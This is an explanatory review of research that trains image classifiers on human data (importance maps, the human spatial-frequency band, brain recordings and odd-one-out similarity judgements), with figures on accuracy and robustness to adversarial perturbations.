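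They tested 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different category. For every network and photograph, a program searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer. The researchers measured the perturbation's size as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and calculated the rank correlation between the perturbation and the human map of the photograph.

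More accurate networks generally tolerated larger perturbations (rank correlation 0.70), but the perturbations that fooled them tended to match human maps less well (correlation −0.53). MixNet-L, which was 79.0% accurate, had an average match of 0.38. EVA, a large transformer and the most accurate network at 89.6%, had a match of −0.15, so the perturbations that fooled it fell mostly on parts of the pictures that people considered unimportant.

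*Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a later version of the study that Feng, Linsley and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2025, compares two ways of improving this trade-off: adversarial training and training on human maps. With both methods, it took larger perturbations to fool the models, and those perturbations matched human maps more closely, but only training on human maps preserved accuracy on ordinary pictures.

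In the 2023 version, the average perturbation needed to fool a ResNet-50 was 14.69 after training on human maps and 23.95 after adversarial training. The network trained on human maps was 14% more accurate. Linsley and colleagues write that it approached the adversarially trained network in tolerance, which is generous, since it tolerated perturbations only about 60% as large. A developer who mainly fears attacks would still have reason to choose adversarial training.

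The improved match with human maps is less surprising than the improved tolerance. The program that computes a perturbation follows the network's gradient, which training had already pushed towards human maps. Perturbations would therefore tend to fall on the areas people find important even if nothing else about the network had changed. The increase in tolerance follows less directly, because the map penalty ignores the overall size of the gradient.

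The search for each perturbation used only three steps at each size, so it may have missed smaller perturbations. On a sample of 100 networks and 100 pictures, a slower, stronger method gave broadly similar results, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two measures of tolerance. The researchers did not show the altered pictures to people, so it remains an assumption that people would notice or be misled by changes to the marked parts.

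### Detecting synthetic faces

Human maps have also helped in a task where people's judgement does not determine the correct answer. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, wanted to train networks to distinguish photographs of real faces from synthetic faces. They showed 363 people pairs of faces and asked them to choose which was real or which was fake, and to highlight the regions that supported their choice. People were right 69.2% of the time, whereas in an earlier experiment with the same pairs but no highlighting, they had done no better than chance. Boyd and colleagues suggest that highlighting made people spend more time on each pair.

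The researchers kept only the markings from correct answers, which gave them maps of 1,821 pictures. They trained each network on an equal mixture of classification loss and the squared difference between its map and the human one. They used class activation maps for the networks instead of gradients. The last layers of a convolutional network produce many small grids, each showing where in the picture a certain feature is strong. A class activation map is the sum of these grids, weighted by how much each feature contributes to the chosen label.

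Boyd and colleagues tested the networks on 600,000 fakes from six image generators and 100,000 real photographs. All four network designs did better with human maps than without them, even when the networks without maps had seven times as many training pictures. Most of the generators were absent from training, so this is a form of robustness to distribution shift. The researchers describe all six generators as unseen, but StyleGAN2 had made half of the synthetic faces in the original pairs. Only five were new, and three of those belong to the same family as StyleGAN2.

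The improvement wasn't always enough to make a detector useful. When the researchers added the human maps to the training of an existing detector, its score rose from 0.554 to 0.591. The score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real photograph, so guessing would give 0.5.

Boyd and colleagues also replaced the human maps with outlines of facial regions drawn by a program. These helped too, but less than the human maps, so some of the benefit came from directing the network to the face and some from the human markings themselves. The network may have found traces in the regions people marked that people cannot see. If so, people helped by narrowing down where to search, even though they could not have named the cue the network used.

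In *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024), Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues extended the method to chest X-rays and to detecting attacks on iris scanners, such as a printed picture of an eye. They estimate that ordinary training would need 2.4 times as many pictures to match the method on irises and 6.1 times as many on X-rays. For synthetic faces, adding pictures to ordinary training did not close the gap.

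A newer iris study from the same university found no benefit from hand-marked maps. Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026), in *VISER*, trained DenseNet121 on six kinds of attack or eye abnormality, tested it on a seventh, and repeated this for each kind. They set the detector to reject 1% of genuine eyes wrongly and counted the attacks that it missed:

| Training | Average share of attacks missed |
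|---|---|
| Labels only | 77.8% |
| Iris outlines drawn by a program | 78.9% |
| Hand-marked maps, three versions | 78.9% to 80.3% |
| Eye-tracking maps, four versions | 67.1% to 69.5% |

Dowling and colleagues suggest that eye tracking records subtle cues that are lost when people mark regions by hand. Some of the eye-tracking data also came from experts, which may have helped. Even the best version missed two thirds of the attacks, and it raised the share missed from 23% to 39% for printed pictures of eyes with patterned contact lenses. The two iris studies used different measures, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the newer one shows that the benefit depends on how researchers collect the maps.

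### What a matching map leaves open

Matching a gradient map does not determine what a network calculates. Suppose two pixels in a cup's handle both have a brightness of 1. One network's score is the sum of the two values and another's is their product. A slight change to either pixel changes both scores at the same rate, so the two networks have identical maps for this picture. If the first pixel turns black, however, the second pixel still affects the sum but no longer affects the product. (Whether a human-like map gives people a true account of a model's reasons is a further question.)

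Training on human maps can also improve a network for reasons unrelated to the places people marked. Any penalty makes it harder to fit the training data exactly, which can stop a network from learning shortcuts. Repeating the training with maps that mark the wrong places would test for this.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studies this kind of training in networks that answer questions about pictures. These networks can often guess the answer without using the picture. If the answer to "What colour is the banana?" is nearly always "yellow" in training, a network can answer from the question alone. One dataset tests for this by making different answers common in the test questions than in training. According to *Taking a HINT* (2019), a network performs better after such a change if training aligns its gradients with maps of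 what people find important.

Shrestha and colleagues repeated the HINT training with reversed maps, which gave the most weight to the least important regions, and with random ones. They did the same for a second method, SCR, which identifies important regions from people's written explanations. These are the accuracies on the collection with changed answers:

| Maps used in training | HINT | SCR |
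|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Based on people's markings or explanations | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The human information made no measurable difference to accuracy. With human maps, HINT's accuracy on its own training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On a second collection, where the common answers did not change, its test accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. This suggests that the penalty helped by weakening the network's learned associations between questions and their usual answers. Shrestha and colleagues got the same benefit from a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. Applying this penalty to 1% of the training data gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

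Training on the correct maps did have some effect on which regions the networks were sensitive to. But even with HINT, the region that most affected a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions only 30% of the time.

This result may not carry over to image classification, where a model has no question from which to guess the answer. In the original ClickMe experiments, Linsley and colleagues added a component to ResNet-50 that gives more weight to some parts of a picture, and trained it on human maps. Accuracy on full ImageNet rose from 72.7% to 73.8%. As a partial control, they replaced each map with a plain rectangle around the painted area, and accuracy was 72.8%. The details of the maps therefore seem to have mattered, although the gain was only about one point. This is a milder test than using random maps, because a rectangle still covers roughly the right area.

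Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, used a stricter control. He started with a trained vision transformer and adjusted only its attention weights, which determine how it combines information from different patches of an image. He trained one version on maps of where people direct their attention in each picture, which an earlier project had approximated from mouse movements. He trained a control version on the same maps, shuffled so that each was paired with the wrong picture.

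The version trained with the correct maps matched people better than both the original and the control, so the maps conveyed information about individual pictures. It also moved slightly towards some human habits, such as attending more to small objects than to large ones. Accuracy stayed level on ordinary photographs. It also stayed level on corrupted ones and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, so more human-like attention did not make the network more robust to corruption or distribution shift.

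The training loss may be part of the reason, because it also penalized changes to the summary of the picture that the network uses to choose a label. If the attention map can change while that summary stays nearly the same, the map is a poor guide to what the label depends on. The method also failed when Knights adapted it to a ResNet-50. The correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

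Knights's network had already learned to classify before it was trained on maps, whereas Fel and colleagues used human maps throughout training, so the maps could influence which features their networks learned. That may explain why only Fel and colleagues reported higher accuracy. But they compared their networks with ones trained only to classify, so part of the gain could have come from having any smooth map as a second target. Training the same transformer on shuffled maps, and on the average human map with its bright centre, would show how much of the gain depended on what people marked in each picture.

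## Training models on the band of image detail people use

Importance maps show where people's cues are in a picture, but cues also differ in scale. A cup's pale shape against a darker wall is a coarse cue, its curved handle is a finer one, and the grain in its glaze is finer still. Researchers have measured which scales people depend on and found that some networks that are hard to attack tend to rely on the same ones. This suggested training networks directly on the human range, but when researchers tried it in 2026, the networks became easier to fool.

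### Coarse and fine detail

A computer can split any picture into wave patterns, which are light and dark stripes of different widths and directions. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of cycles, or pairs of light and dark stripes, that fit across the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a pattern with 2 cycles has stripes 56 pixels wide, enough to show roughly where the cup is. At 28 cycles the stripes are 4 pixels wide, and at 56 cycles they are 2 pixels wide. The finest possible pattern has 112 cycles, with stripes 1 pixel wide.

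Low frequencies carry coarse layout and high frequencies carry fine texture. A sharp edge, such as the outline of the handle, contributes to many frequencies, so a band rarely corresponds to a single cue. Researchers measure the width of a band in octaves, where one octave is a doubling of frequency, for example from 28 to 56 cycles.

### How noise revealed the human band

If people depend on one band, noise in that band should stop them from recognizing objects, while equally strong noise in other bands should do little harm. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues tested this in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023). They turned 1,100 ImageNet photographs grey, reduced the contrast to a fifth and added noise in one of seven octave-wide bands. Fourteen people then sorted the pictures into 16 categories, with no time limit.

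For each band, the researchers estimated how much noise it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. If weak noise at around 40 cycles is enough but even the strongest noise at 4 cycles is not, people must depend much more on detail near 40 cycles. Sensitivity to noise forms a hump when plotted across all the bands, and the researchers took the hump's width at half its height as the width of the band people use.

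People used a band one octave wide, from roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found similarly narrow bands for letters and striped patterns, but the researchers had expected a wider band for photographs because they contain cues of many sizes.

All 76 networks tested had wider bands than people, from 2.3 to 6.0 octaves. The highest frequency in the human band is twice the lowest. In the narrowest network band it is about five times the lowest, and in the widest about 63 times, which covers almost the whole range tested. Noise that people could ignore therefore made the networks fail.

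Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing a network's band to match the human one might make it more robust. Networks with narrower bands had higher shape scores, and differences in width accounted for 29% of the variation in those scores. But their results on adversarial perturbations suggested the opposite. An adversarially trained network had the widest band, and ResNet-50s with more adversarial training tended to have wider bands.

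Even that result depends on how researchers measure the band. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Adversarially trained networks do badly on faint pictures even without noise, so Gavrikov and Keuper measured each network's accuracy relative to its own score on those noise-free pictures. After this correction, the adversarially trained networks had some of the narrowest bands. The band's centre frequency did not correlate significantly with any of the paper's measures of accuracy or robustness.

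They also found some support for the view that human limits are a poor target for training. Networks that could make some use of very fine detail tended to be more accurate on ordinary pictures, corrupted pictures and drawings, although they were less robust to adversarial perturbations. People would be unlikely to recognize anything from that detail alone. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that this fine detail might be a shortcut that happens to work in all of their test datasets, though they think this unlikely because the datasets are so different.

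### Matching a network to brain activity

Networks trained on brain recordings lent support to the idea of training on the human band. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained networks both to classify pictures and to reproduce activity in a person's visual cortex. The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The main results use scans of one volunteer looking at 9,841 photographs.

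The classifier needed brain responses to many pictures that the volunteer had never seen, so the researchers first trained a small network for each of seven brain regions to predict that region's response to a photograph. The regions ran from V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, to a later region called TO.

The classifier itself had one shared body and two outputs. One output named the object and the other predicted the brain response. Training minimized the sum of two errors:

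total loss = classification loss + α × squared difference between the network's brain output and the stand-in's prediction

The number α sets the weight given to matching the brain response during training. Both outputs use shared layers, so training the model to match the brain also changes the information available for naming the object.

Training on any second task might make a network harder to fool. To test this, the researchers trained one control network to match the outputs of an untrained stand-in, which had nothing to do with the brain. Two more controls used the trained stand-ins for V1 and TO but with the pictures shuffled, so the targets were realistic brain responses that carried no information about the picture being classified. For example, a network classifying a cup might be trained to match the predicted response to a dog.

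The controls were about as easy to fool as an ordinary network, while all seven networks trained on correctly matched responses were more robust to adversarial perturbations. The benefit grew along the visual pathway: training on responses from V1 and the next region, V2, helped least, V4 helped more, and TO helped most. The same order appeared with other kinds of attack, with data from three other volunteers, and when the researchers reused the networks to write captions. It also held on the small pictures of CIFAR-100, but the gains were smaller.

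The order of the regions may partly reflect the quality of the data. TO had the cleanest scans and the most accurate stand-in, which may have helped its network learn more. The researchers also reported accuracy under attack as a share of each network's accuracy on ordinary pictures, so it is unclear whether matching the brain made the networks less accurate overall.

*Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) got weaker results with another kind of recording, electroencephalography, which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

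### A correlation of 0.98

Training networks to match brain responses made them more robust, but it was unclear which property of those responses was responsible. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, had proposed that such networks are robust partly because they come to rely more on coarse detail. A rival explanation was that they come to rely on the human band. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested both explanations, starting with the seven brain-matched networks and their controls.

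The researchers measured how much each network relied on each frequency band by analyzing the perturbations that fooled it. The program that computes a perturbation can change each pixel only slightly, so it concentrates the change where the network is most sensitive. The researchers split each perturbation into frequencies and calculated the share of its power in each band. For instance, if 20% of the power fell in the human band for an ordinary network and 22% for a brain-matched one, the brain-matched network's reliance on that band would be two percentage points higher.

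They then compared these shifts with the networks' gains in robustness. The clearest correlations were:

| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 across ten networks means that ranking them by reliance on the human band gave almost the same order as ranking them by robustness. The shifts were small, but they also appeared when the researchers used other kinds and strengths of perturbation. On this evidence, a developer might reasonably expect that training a network to use the human band would give the benefit of brain-matching without brain scans.

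### Training on the human band directly

To test that, Shao and colleagues altered the training pictures. Each wave pattern in a picture has a strength and a position. They kept the strengths but shifted the waves outside a chosen band to random positions. A scrambled picture of a cup has the usual amount of coarse and fine detail, but only the detail in the chosen band still lines up to form a cup. A network that relies on detail outside the band will do badly on these pictures during training.

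The researchers replaced 30% of the training pictures with scrambled versions for a weak dose and 50% for a strong one. For each condition, they trained five ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories, then tested them on unscrambled photographs with adversarial perturbations of seven strengths.

Besides the human band, they tried three ranges of coarse detail. One included only frequencies below about 3.5 cycles. The other two followed the blur used by Li and colleagues and by Jang and Tong in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024). Both groups had trained networks on a mixture of clear and blurry pictures. Blur removes fine detail gradually, so these two ranges included part of the human band. If that band had been the source of the earlier successes with blur, keeping only that band should have worked best.

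It worked worst. Reliance on the human band rose as intended, but robustness fell, and it fell further with the stronger dose. The next table includes this result and the follow-up experiments:

| Detail left intact in the altered pictures | Robustness to adversarial perturbations, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human band only | Lower, especially with the strong dose |
| Coarse detail only, three versions | About the same or slightly higher |
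| Human band in some pictures, coarse detail in others | Lower |
| Everything except the human band | Lower |
| Everything except coarse detail | Lower still |

The brain-matched networks relied more on both bands, so the mixed condition tested whether the bands help only in combination. Networks trained this way also relied more on both, but they were still easier to fool than ordinary networks. But each altered picture kept only one of the bands, so the networks had less opportunity to learn cues that span both.

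The last two rows come from a reverse test, in which scrambling coarse detail did more damage than scrambling only the human band. The human band is therefore of some use in resisting attack, but it isn't uniquely important.

Part of the fall in robustness may come from a general loss of accuracy. The researchers measured the networks' accuracy under attack without adjusting for accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a network that had learned less would also score lower. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the networks trained on coarse detail were also shown heavily scrambled pictures and their scores did not fall.

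### How much coarse detail explains

The small benefit from coarse detail leaves some room for Li and colleagues' hypothesis. To compare this benefit fairly with that of brain-matching, Shao and colleagues trained more networks, starting from one that had already learned to classify, as they had for the brain-matched networks. What the starting network had learned was hard to override, and for the range below 3.5 cycles the researchers had to scramble 80% of the pictures.

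These networks shifted towards coarse detail about twice as far as the brain-matched ones in one condition and up to four times as far in the other. Networks in the first condition were no more robust than any of the seven brain-matched networks. Those in the second, which was based on Jang and Tong's mixture of blurs, were about as robust as the network matched to a region called LO. If brain-matching improved robustness mainly by creating a preference for coarse detail, these larger shifts should have improved it at least as much.

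Shao and colleagues call the gains modest, which may understate the second result. In the 2024 experiments, the LO network was more robust than the networks matched to V1, V2 or V4, so a network trained without brain data was as robust as a fairly good brain-matched one. But the LO network had barely shifted towards coarse detail, so it must have become robust in some other way.

The benefit also depends on the method. Removing the unwanted frequencies instead of scrambling them shifted reliance less precisely and did not improve robustness. An earlier conference summary of the project, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), describes another version that used noise to suppress unwanted bands. That version also failed for both coarse detail and the human band.

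People recognize objects using a narrow band of spatial frequencies, and training a network on blurred images does not necessarily make its band more like theirs. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, a network trained on both blurred and sharp images learned to recognize objects over a broader range of frequencies than the networks it was compared with.

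### Why the correlation misled

Matching networks to the brain changed several of their properties at once. In the 2024 experiments, the networks matched to later regions generally chose shape over texture more often, and their outputs changed less abruptly when the input changed slightly. Any property that increases from V1 to TO will correlate strongly with robustness across these networks, whether or not it makes them more robust. Training on the band alone isolated one of these properties.

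Shao and colleagues suggest that the brain's robust features may be concentrated in the human band. Training a network on this band, like training it on importance maps, teaches it where to look but not which information to extract. For example, the curve of a cup's handle and the weave of the cloth beneath it could both produce patterns at 40 cycles per image. A network could then use the human band but recognize the cup by the weave, instead of by the handle as a person would.

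The researchers looked for signs of this by measuring how closely the networks' representations matched the volunteer's brain activity on 1,000 photographs. Most of the networks trained on particular bands resembled V1, V4 and TO no more than ordinary networks did. Networks trained with the strong version of the mixed blur came slightly closer to V1 and V4, but matched them far less closely than networks trained to match those regions. Even the networks trained on both bands, which relied on the different frequencies most like the brain-matched networks did, were no closer to the brain.

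This supports the distinction between where and what but does not identify the missing information. The brain-matched networks were also trained on the same volunteer's scans, so their high scores show what direct training can achieve and are not independent evidence that resembling the brain makes a network robust.

### How a network arranges its categories

Shao and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how the network arranges categories internally, which other researchers had already proposed for human vision. ResNet-18 turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers before it assigns a label. The lists for all possible pictures of cups form a kind of cloud, and those for bowls form another. If each cloud is compact and a flat boundary can separate the two, a small change to a picture is less likely to move its list across the boundary.

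Suppose a network had just one internal number and answered "cup" below 5 and "bowl" above it. If all cups fell between 1 and 3, an attacker would have to shift the number by at least 2 to change the answer. If they were spread between 0 and 4.5, a shift of slightly more than 0.5 would be enough for some of them. (The network also has to keep small changes in the pixels from causing large changes in the number, or wide spacing will not protect it.)

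On this account, nobody has to specify which frequencies a network should use. Cues that stay stable across different pictures of cups help keep the cloud compact, so a network that learns a compact arrangement will come to rely on them. Some of those cues happen to lie in coarse detail and in the human band. Greater reliance on the band would then be a side effect of a better arrangement, and forcing a network to rely on the band would not produce that arrangement.

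Some experiments support this. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the earlier brain-matching paper, reports that categories become more compact and easier to separate in later regions of the visual pathway. Brain-matched networks can inherit these properties, which predict how much more robust the networks become. The researchers also trained networks only on the arrangement of categories in the brain, rather than on the brain's response to each picture. Training on later regions again produced more robust networks.

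That experiment is stronger evidence than another correlation because the researchers imposed the property and then measured the result. But it only broadly reproduced the pattern of gains, and the same group ran both this test and the original brain-matching experiments. If the theory is right, the useful property is not distinctively human, so a developer could try to make categories compact and well separated without using brain scans or copying any limit of human sight.

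Lu and colleagues trained networks on pictures altered to mimic a child's developing sight, and their results also suggest that a frequency band is too crude a target. They tested blur, colour and contrast separately. The contrast step, which deletes weak wave patterns at any frequency, gave the largest gains in robustness to adversarial perturbations and to most image corruptions. They argue that strong coarse patterns carry an object's overall structure, while weak coarse patterns add little more than uniform texture. Two patterns in the same band can therefore differ in how useful they are for recognizing an object.

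### What the experiment leaves untested

Shao and colleagues changed only the training pictures. In the brain, preferences for certain frequencies partly reflect how the visual system is built, and neighbouring cells can prefer different frequencies. Building such preferences into a network might work better than teaching them through scrambled pictures. Li and colleagues found that a fixed blurring layer in front of a network made it more robust to adversarial perturbations. But such a layer also changes the gradients that an attacker uses to compute a perturbation, so the network may seem more robust only because the attack has become worse at finding its weaknesses.

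The tests of the human band also used one small network design and 50 categories, so larger networks or transformers might respond differently. The researchers compared coarse-detail training with brain-matching from the same starting point, but they did not repeat that comparison for the human band.

The most important gap in the 2026 experiments is that they measured robustness only to adversarial perturbations, which an attacker can place inside the human band as easily as outside it. Subramanian and colleagues argued for a narrower band because people can ignore noise outside it. A network confined to the human band might therefore be more robust to the fine speckle of a poor camera or to broad shadows across a scene, even though it is easier to attack.

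## Training models on human judgements of similarity

Shao and colleagues suspect that robustness depends more on how a network arranges its categories than on which frequencies it uses. Researchers seeking a more human-like arrangement can use brain recordings as a guide, or they can ask people which pictures are alike.

### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, so they consider the fox and the cat the most similar pair. Most vision models pick the cat, which Lampinen and Greff attribute to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

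Each answer compares only three pictures, but many answers together show how similar people find different objects. If people pair the fox with the cat whether the third picture shows a starfish, a cake or a truck, they see the two as similar. If they pair the fox with a dog and leave out the cat, they see the fox as more similar to the dog. The THINGS collection contains 4.7 million such answers from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects with one picture of each. People often disagree, so even an excellent model could match only about 67% of the answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

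A network can do the task without instructions. To measure how similar two pictures are for the network, a program multiplies the two lists of internal numbers that represent them, number by number, and adds up the products. The picture outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. For training, the program turns the three similarities into probabilities:

probability of a pair = e^(similarity of that pair) / sum of e^(similarity) over all three pairs

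Suppose a network's similarities are 2 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and cat, and 0 for starfish and cat. The pairs' probabilities of being the most similar are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network picks the cat as the odd one out. If a person picked the starfish, the loss is −log 0.24, or about 1.4. Training reduces the loss by making the fox and the cat more similar relative to the other pairs.

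Ordinary training does little to produce such an arrangement. A classifier has to separate tabby cats from everything else, but its loss does not directly encourage it to place tabbies closer to other cats than to raccoons, as Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*.

### How direct fitting damaged fine distinctions

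Early attempts left the network itself unchanged. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017), Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths weighted each of a network's internal numbers so that the resulting similarities matched people's ratings as closely as possible.

In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried a more flexible version, in which each new number was a mixture of all the old ones. For one version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, fitting the mixture to THINGS raised agreement with people from 46.7% to 60.1%. But when the researchers trained simple classifiers on the new lists, with five examples per category, average accuracy fell from 67.7% to 47.6%.

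The choice of triplets explains much of this damage. Three objects picked at random from THINGS usually belong to different categories, so people's answers show that animals belong together but contain little information about how two breeds of dog differ. Fitting only to those answers can discard whatever distinguishes the breeds. To measure this, the researchers found the closest neighbour of each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures before and after fitting, and it stayed the same for only 12.2% of them.

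They solved the problem by adding a term that penalizes changes in which pictures are close neighbours:

total loss = (1 − α) × error on human answers + α × change in close neighbours + λ × departure from the original representation

α sets the balance between matching people and preserving fine distinctions, and λ sets how strongly the loss also penalises reshaping the representation. With this loss, 76.3% of pictures kept their closest neighbour, and five-example accuracy rose to 69.9%, above its starting value. Agreement with people was less than a tenth of a point lower than with the damaging fit. The method of fitting therefore caused the damage, which a human-like arrangement does not require.

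The benefit was largest for broad categories, and on the two most fine-grained collections some CLIP networks lost up to 1.1 points. Networks trained only on ImageNet did not improve consistently. The human answers mattered. When the researchers replaced them with answers chosen to differ from people's, performance stayed the same or fell substantially. In Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversed importance maps had worked as well as human ones.

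### How AligNet works

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, went further and retrained whole networks. Training directly on THINGS did not work, because 1,854 pictures are too few for a large network, and this training nearly always made the networks worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example each. The researchers therefore used the human answers to build a teacher model that could label many more pictures, and called the resulting collection AligNet.

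The teacher was a large version of SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP. The researchers kept its weights fixed and trained one extra layer to convert its lists of numbers:

new list = W × old list + b

W is a table of weights that mixes the old numbers, and b is a list of constants. The researchers trained this layer on estimates of how people would divide their answers, not just on single choices. For example, if 80% of people would pick the starfish, the teacher should give that answer a probability of 0.8. A penalty on W helped preserve fine distinctions. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

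Next, the researchers ran the teacher on about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and grouped similar pictures into 500 clusters. They built ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet. Triplets chosen at random worked much worse, perhaps because three unrelated pictures contain little information about what belongs together.

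Finally, they trained other networks, called students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities by minimizing this loss:

loss = average over triplets of [p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃)] + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The three values of p are the teacher's probabilities that each pair is the most similar, and the three values of q are the student's. The symbol θ stands for the student's current weights and θ₀ for its weights before this training. The last term adds up the squared changes in the weights, and λ sets how strongly the loss discourages them, so that the student keeps most of what it had already learned. (The program divides the student's similarities by 100 before it computes q, so a given difference in similarity counts for less.)

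Suppose that, for the fox, starfish and cat, the teacher gives fox and cat a probability of 0.8 and each of the other two pairs 0.1. A student that gives fox and cat 0.24, fox and starfish 0.67, and starfish and cat 0.09 would score about 0.78 on the part in brackets. A student that matched the teacher exactly would score zero.

### Agreement with people

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people, with five people answering each triplet. Some triplets required broad comparisons between categories and others fine comparisons within one. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same title, give the full scores. These are the results for three of the students, before and after training on AligNet:

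| The three pictures | One person's agreement with the others | ViT-B | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From three categories | 61.9% | 36.1% → 67.7% | 57.4% → 68.6% | 46.9% → 68.5% |
| All from one category | 65.9% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 53.4% → 60.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 88.7% → 94.0% | 89.7% → 93.5% | 82.0% → 93.8% |

ViT-B is a vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. In two of the three rows, the students agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, but the comparison favours the students. The researchers compared each student with the majority of all five people, but each person with the majority of only the other four. A model that always gives the typical answer will score higher than most individuals, who sometimes give unusual answers.

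Part of ViT-B's improvement came from copying a strong teacher. In a control, students copied SigLIP without the layer fitted to human answers. ViT-B still made about two thirds of its full gain on the broad comparisons, reaching 56.2%, and about four fifths on the fine ones, reaching 57.0%. But DINOv2's score on the broad comparisons fell from 57.4% to 49.4%, so its whole gain on them depended on the human data.

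The students also became uncertain about many of the same triplets as people. The researchers used response time as a sign of human uncertainty because people took longer over triplets on which they disagreed, although the correlation between response time and disagreement was only 0.33 to 0.44. A student's uncertainty was highest when its three probabilities were equal. On the broad comparisons, the correlation between response time and the students' uncertainty was at most 0.18 before training and between about 0.4 and 0.5 afterwards (the paper and its supplement give slightly different figures).

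### Accuracy and robustness

For most of the other tests, the researchers froze each student and trained a simple classifier on its lists of numbers. With one example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of student and picture collection. Much of this gain came from the teacher, since students that copied the unfitted teacher did almost as well. The human data added a small but statistically significant improvement.

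The tests of distribution shift used BREEDS, four collections in which the training and test pictures show different members of the same broad category. For instance, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognize poodles and German shepherds. Every student improved on all four collections. On one, some students did better than the teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as a hint that the human data mattered more here than the teacher's other knowledge. They do not report BREEDS results for students of the unfitted teacher, which would have tested this directly.

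BREEDS also tests a skill unusually close to the one AligNet is used to train, which is grouping pictures by broad category. A network trained only on AligNet, from random weights, did about as well on two of the BREEDS collections as students with extensive earlier training. But it reached only about 27% on ImageNet with one example per category, compared with 56% for a SigLIP student of the same size. Better results on BREEDS therefore do not mean that a model would also work well with a new camera or an unfamiliar background.

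Results on other kinds of disturbance were mixed. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 points on photographs selected because networks tend to misclassify them. These photographs are unaltered, so the test doesn't measure robustness to adversarial perturbations. The average gain was 1.8 points on corrupted pictures and 1.4 on drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and the SigLIP students became slightly worse on both. SigLIP 2, a stronger successor, improved very little or got worse on this group of tests.

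The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) says the models show "no loss in performance", which is too strong given these declines. Still, the students improved by an average of 1.5% on a version of ImageNet's ordinary test with corrected labels, so a more human-like arrangement did not generally make them less accurate.

### The U-shaped relation

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 networks with more than 425,000 human judgements of similarity, then tested how well each network learned new categories from 1 to 80 examples. The most human-like networks did best, but performance did not rise steadily with human-likeness, since the least human-like networks generally did better than those in the middle.

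The researchers had predicted this U shape with a mathematical argument. Suppose a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like the cup than the lamp?" If the learner arranges objects differently, a share ε of the answers will be wrong from the learner's point of view. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is:

information = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

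An answer gives 0.53 bits of information when 10% of answers are wrong and none when half are wrong. It also gives 0.53 bits when 90% are wrong, because a learner that knows most answers are wrong can reverse them.

Tests of distribution shift showed the same pattern. The next table gives the average accuracy of three groups of five networks, sorted by how closely their similarities correlated with people's:

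| Test pictures | Most human-like | Nearest the average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that networks tend to misclassify | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

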